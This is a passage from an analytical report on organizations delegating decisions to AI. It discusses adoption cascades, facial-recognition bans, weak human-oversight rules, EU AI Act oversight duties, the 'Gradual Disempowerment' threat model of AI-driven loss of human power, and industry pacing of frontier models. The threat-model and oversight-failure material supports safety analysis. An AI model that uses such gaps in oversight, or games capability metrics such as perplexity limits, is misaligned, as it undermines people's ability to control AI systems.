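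Ahmadjian and Robinson counted a firm as downsizing in any year when its workforce shrank by at least 5%. The share of firms downsizing rose from 5.9% in 1990 to 24% in 1997. Low profits and weak sales made downsizing more likely, and firms with more foreign shareholders were quicker to act. Old, prestigious and high-paying firms held back, as did large firms while downsizing was rare. These traits restrained firms less as downsizing spread.

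Ahmadjian and Robinson attribute this to safety in numbers. In 1993 the electronics company Pioneer told 35 senior employees to choose between retirement and dismissal. The press treated it as a sign that permanent employment was ending, and Pioneer withdrew the plan within weeks. A few years later, similar announcements attracted little attention. The pattern held when Ahmadjian and Robinson allowed for the possibility that large firms waited because they could afford more years of losses. It was much weaker for cuts of 10% or more, perhaps because these were still rare enough to stand out.

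Firms abandoned less than these figures suggest. Kambayashi and Kato (2026), in *Long-term Employment in Japan*, used national surveys from 1982 to 2022 to estimate the share of workers still with the same employer ten years later. Among male graduates in their thirties and early forties with at least five years at their firm, that share stayed at about 80%. The two studies can both be right, because a firm that loses 6% of its staff to retirement and resignation in a year and hires nobody has downsized without dismissing anyone. Job stability fell mainly among new entrants. For male graduates aged 20 to 24 with less than five years at their firm, the share dropped from over 70% to about 30%.

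An employer that wants to drop an AI tool might also hesitate to go first, and a joint announcement by several employers would keep any one of them from standing out. But employers may also feel safe abandoning a safeguard once enough others have, including human review of rejections, which protects applicants much as permanent employment protected workers. Public criticism would do most to prevent this if it came when the first few employers stopped reviewing rejections.

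### Imitation: publish results, failures and refusals

Firms that copy in order to learn should respond to better information. A single published result can stop a cascade of copying, and news about domestic rivals changed firms' spending plans in the European Central Bank's experiment. But no firms in that experiment, or in the Italian and German ones, were told that their rivals' tools had failed, so the evidence for publishing failures is still indirect.

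Organizations considering an AI tool need more than a count of adopters. If 200 employers buy a screening tool and 60 drop it within two years, an employer considering it should also learn how many dropped it, why they did, and how many good applicants the tool rejected in a random sample that recruiters checked. Vendors will not volunteer this information, and employers may fear lawsuits if they disclose it, so a law or a condition of public contracts would probably have to require it.

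Publicizing error rates would help less if firms copy others to look respectable, because such firms may not care about error rates. They might care that an admired employer considered the tool and declined it. But employers usually leave no public trace of declining a tool, while they may issue a press release when they buy one.

### Whether bans on facial recognition spread and lasted

City bans on police use of facial recognition are a rare case of public refusal. Roughly 18 US cities had bans by the end of 2020, and five more municipalities adopted them in 2021, according to Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police*. No others did in 2022 or 2023, and some places repealed theirs.

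New Orleans passed its ban on facial recognition in December 2020. Its police had admitted hiding their use of the technology from the city council for years, according to the privacy group EPIC (2022). In July 2022 the council let the police use it again under new restrictions, according to *As Cities Face Violent Crime Surge, Tide Is Changing* (2022), by the trade group Security Industry Association. That month Virginia dropped its year-old ban on use by local police. California's legislature failed to make a temporary ban permanent, leaving it to expire at the end of 2022, according to CPO Magazine. Reuters' *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* (2022) links the reversals to a surge in crime and more lobbying by developers.

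The bans are weak evidence that one city's refusal leads others to refuse. New Orleans passed its ban at the end of a year of protests over George Floyd's death in police custody, and other cities may have been reacting to the same events rather than to each other. The bans also cover only 23 municipalities in a country with thousands of police departments.

Narrower limits have done better. Security Management's *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs* reports that by 2025 Maryland, Montana, Vermont and Virginia prohibited police from using facial recognition to identify or track people in real time. A privacy specialist quoted in the article said the number of places with limits or bans had been growing steadily. Virginia gave up a general ban but restricted the most intrusive use. Ann Arbor, Michigan, planned to vote on a rule against using a match as the sole or primary evidence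 in a prosecution. Such a rule would allow adoption but restrict delegation, since police could still search with the software but prosecutors could not rely mainly on a match.

Even narrower limits may not last if the problem a tool is meant to solve gets worse. In August 2025 New Orleans was considering giving police warrantless access to 5,000 private cameras, 200 of them with facial recognition, according to the Institute for Justice's *Public Interest Law Firm Calls on New Orleans City Council* (2025). The police department's years of secret use also show that a rule can fail unnoticed if no one checks compliance.

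### Mandates: change the rule or the buyer's terms

When an organization delegates decisions to AI because a government, customer or parent company requires it, whoever set the requirement has to change it. This would probably work, because cities and Medicare's contractors changed what they did when the rules changed. But the new rule needs as much force as the old one. At the Chinese device maker, a third of branches ignored a memo that relaxed a quota imposed by formal order.

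Large customers can change their contract terms without waiting for legislation. An employer could require its staffing agencies to have a recruiter read a random fifth of the applications their software rejects and report how many rejections were wrong. The employer would also need to check some of those applications itself, since an agency could invent the figures.

The prospect of a rule can affect plans before the rule exists. In August 2019, Lee, Larsen and colleagues surveyed 1,245 managers at American businesses with at least 50 employees for *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* (2019). All read a short introduction to AI. Some then read about a law or regulator, while a control group read about bias, safety and privacy without mention of the law. On average, the managers then said they would use AI in 3.4 business processes the following year.

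The Algorithmic Accountability Act was a bill that would have made companies disclose how their AI systems work and what effects they have. Managers who read about it planned to use AI in 0.55 fewer processes on average, a drop of 16%. A reminder that existing laws on negligence, employment and civil rights already apply to AI had at least as large an effect. Reading about what their own industry's regulator was doing had a smaller effect, which could be due to chance.

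The managers may have been reacting more to legal risk in general than to the bill's specific terms. Planned adoption fell most clearly at firms with revenue below $10 million, but the bill targeted companies with annual receipts of at least $50 million or data on more than a million consumers. A vague threat of regulation might therefore deter harmless uses of AI as much as harmful ones. Managers who read about regulation also planned to spend a larger share of their AI budgets on strategy and a smaller share on training staff, which could leave employees less able to notice a system's errors.

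The journal version, *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2022), reports the same trade-off between concern about ethics and plans to adopt AI. Their Brookings piece, *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, acknowledges that the survey measured intentions, not behaviour. The survey also predates ChatGPT and did not cover who would make the final decisions. It is fair evidence that legal risk makes managers hesitate to adopt AI, but it shows little about delegation.

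### Why a human reviewer may not be enough

Many governments have tried to make delegation safe by requiring a person to oversee the system. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents and argued that people usually cannot do what these policies expect of them.

| What the policy relies on | Number of policies | Green's objection |
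|---|---|---|
| Restrictions on decisions made solely by a machine | 20 | An employer or agency can escape the rule by adding a token reviewer |
| A person's discretion to overrule the system | 14 | People often reject good advice and accept bad advice |
| "Meaningful" human input | 7 | No policy defines it, and its usual ingredients are hard to achieve or do not improve decisions |

Green cites police officers in London who thought a facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they were. In Detroit, police arrested a man solely because of a clearly wrong match. American judges, by contrast, often overruled recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates. Green also argued that oversight rules do harm by making a faulty system look acceptable and shifting the blame for its errors to the junior official who was supposed to catch them.

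The evidence is more mixed than Green's conclusion suggests. Green cites an evaluation in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewing court filings with AI's help tended to rely too much on its wrong recommendations, but they differed only slightly from unassisted reviewers. More accurate AI may also make reviewers less careful. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) cites a study in which experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones when the AI was better.

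According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), effective oversight requires overseers with the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information and suitable intentions. An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre suggests that power and information are not enough. In 2023 Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, asked 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants. A third had no AI, a third received advice from a system that considered gender and nationality and strongly favoured men, and the rest received advice from a system that ignored both.

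The professionals could reject the advice, and the researchers had warned those with the first system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Those professionals were still as likely to follow its advice as the others were to follow the fair system's. The fair system reduced bias against women but not bias by nationality. This suggests that removing bias from a system is better than hoping its users will correct it, though even the fair system did not stop users from acting on their own prejudices. The choices were artificial, with only a few euros at stake, so people who face real applicants and an appeals process might be more careful.

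Green proposes institutional oversight instead. Before starting, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all, provide evidence that any human review works, and win public approval. This rightly puts the burden of proof on the agency, but public approval depends on current politics, as the reversal in New Orleans showed.

### The European Union's oversight duties

The EU's AI Act, which classifies many uses of AI in hiring as high-risk, contains the most ambitious oversight duty. Article 14 requires providers to design each high-risk system so that its overseers can understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. The design must also enable overseers to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Article 26 requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority.

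The EU AI Act is meant to prevent token review. Article 6 exempts some systems from the high-risk rules, but *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reports that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, adding a person does not take a system out of the high-risk category if that person cannot in fact overturn the result. But a reviewer who can overturn results may never do so. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) notes that it is hard to say how effective oversight must be when nobody has defined "safe enough". It also argues that an overseer who monitors a system and steps in when necessary may protect people better than one who signs off on every decision.

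Suppose software rejects 2,000 applicants a day, 2% of them wrongly, and one reviewer has eight hours a day to check the rejections. The reviewer could spend about 14 seconds on each, which is too little to judge most of them, or 16 minutes on each of 30 chosen at random. Over 20 working days, the random sample should uncover about 12 errors. If an update doubled the error rate, the count would rise to about 24, which is unlikely to be chance. The sample would therefore reveal the problem, but on average it would correct fewer than one of the 40 wrongful rejections made each day. An employer needs the sample to know whether its delegation is safe, and an appeals process for the applicants the sample misses.

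Employers could test reviewers as well as software. If an employer hid 100 obviously wrong rejections among the real ones and the reviewer caught 30, the reviewer's true catch rate for such errors would probably be between 21% and 39%. Regulators could ask for the catch rate instead of asking whether review is "meaningful".

None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The delay gives employers more time to prepare, but they may also use it to let go of the recruiters who could act as competent overseers.

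### Norms: guidelines and liability

Where people defer to AI because their profession expects it, a new guideline can reach thousands of organizations at once. It should include when to overrule the system, which the professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' study asked for. They also said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, so a guideline that binds only the individual may fail where the employer rewards speed.

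Liability can discourage or encourage delegation to AI. The reminder of existing law made managers plan to use less AI, but fear of a lawsuit may lead a doctor to follow AI advice that she doubts. Mock jurors were much more lenient towards a radiologist who had first read the scan without AI. Courts or legislators could therefore protect professionals who record an independent judgment, and hold organizations liable if they never measured their system's errors. Doctors could then disagree with the system at less legal risk, and their employers would have a stronger reason to check it. No experiment has yet tested whether these changes would reduce deference to AI in practice.

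### Competition: why one firm's restraint achieves little

The measures so far may fail where delegation gives firms a real advantage. Publishing results would only confirm that the tool pays, and an employer that follows a cautious guideline may lose business to one that does not. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this kind of competition could eventually deprive people of influence over society, even if no AI system ever rebels. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

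1. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in more and more kinds of work, including management and government.
2. Companies and states that replace people outcompete those that do not, so refusing becomes costly.
3. Institutions have served people's interests partly because they needed people as workers, consumers, taxpayers and soldiers. As that need shrinks, so does the incentive to serve them.
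4. Voting and consumer choice lose force, and losses in one area deepen those in others. For example, companies that no longer depend on workers can use their wealth to influence politics and culture.
5. People eventually have too little power left to reverse the process.

Human ownership of companies may not be enough to ensure that AI serves people, even if owners can instruct it. Many people own very little, and even owners may have to let AI run their companies as competition demands. Their ownership also depends on a state that continues to enforce it.

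Another objection is that governments have often stopped harmful competition, for instance by limiting working hours for every employer at once. The reply is that workers won many of those limits by striking and voting, and strikes lose their force if employers no longer need workers. The disagreement is therefore largely about timing. Societies can impose limits on competitors while people still have bargaining power, but it is uncertain whether they will see the need early enough.

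The second step is also weaker today than the argument requires. Few executives have yet noticed any effect of AI on their firm's productivity, and many organizations, such as ministries and courts, face little competition. Most firms could probably still refuse to delegate a decision without going out of business. That may change as AI improves, and present conditions cannot refute the argument because it is about where the process leads. It would be an early sign that the argument is right if people overruled AI less often and organizations lost the staff who could take decisions back.

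Anthropic recently provided a test of restraint by a single competitor. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The delay was meant to give it time to improve security and alignment (making the model behave as intended). Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable, which briefly limits how much of that research it delegates to AI.

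The AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) estimates that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The effect could be this small if a rival is close behind. For example, if the leading company stops for six weeks and its closest rival is three days behind, the rival reaches the next level only three days later than the leader would have.

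The estimate comes from a model, and nobody will be able to observe what would have happened without the delay. It also leaves out other possible benefits, such as a safer next model from Anthropic or other companies following Anthropic's example. A company acting alone can make its own systems safer, just as an employer can restore human review for its own applicants, but it can do much less about the pace of its industry.

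Restraint is also easier when the product is defective. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because it fell short in alignment tests. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Waiting about a month to avoid releasing a model that might embarrass the company is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead.

On the day of Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as the metric. Common limits would solve the main problem with acting alone, since no participant would gain by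 continuing while the others waited.

Limits on model capabilities would work only if the measure is sound and enough companies take part. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also warned that a limit based on it would push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. A company could then make its models more capable without approaching the limit.

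Companies outside the agreement limit what it can achieve. If the three leading companies stopped for a year but a fourth, four months behind, kept going, the next level of capability would arrive at most four months late. The leaders would also have to decide whether to keep waiting once the fourth had overtaken them.

Employers would be easier to regulate than AI companies because a national law can cover nearly all the employers competing for a given worker. Suppose an employer rejects 50,000 applications a year, and having a person read each one costs $4. If it acts alone, it pays $200,000 that its competitors save. If the law requires all of them to do the same, it still pays but is no longer at a disadvantage. Inspectors would then need to check how long reviewers spent on each application and how often they overruled the software, or employers that skimped on review would regain the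 advantage.
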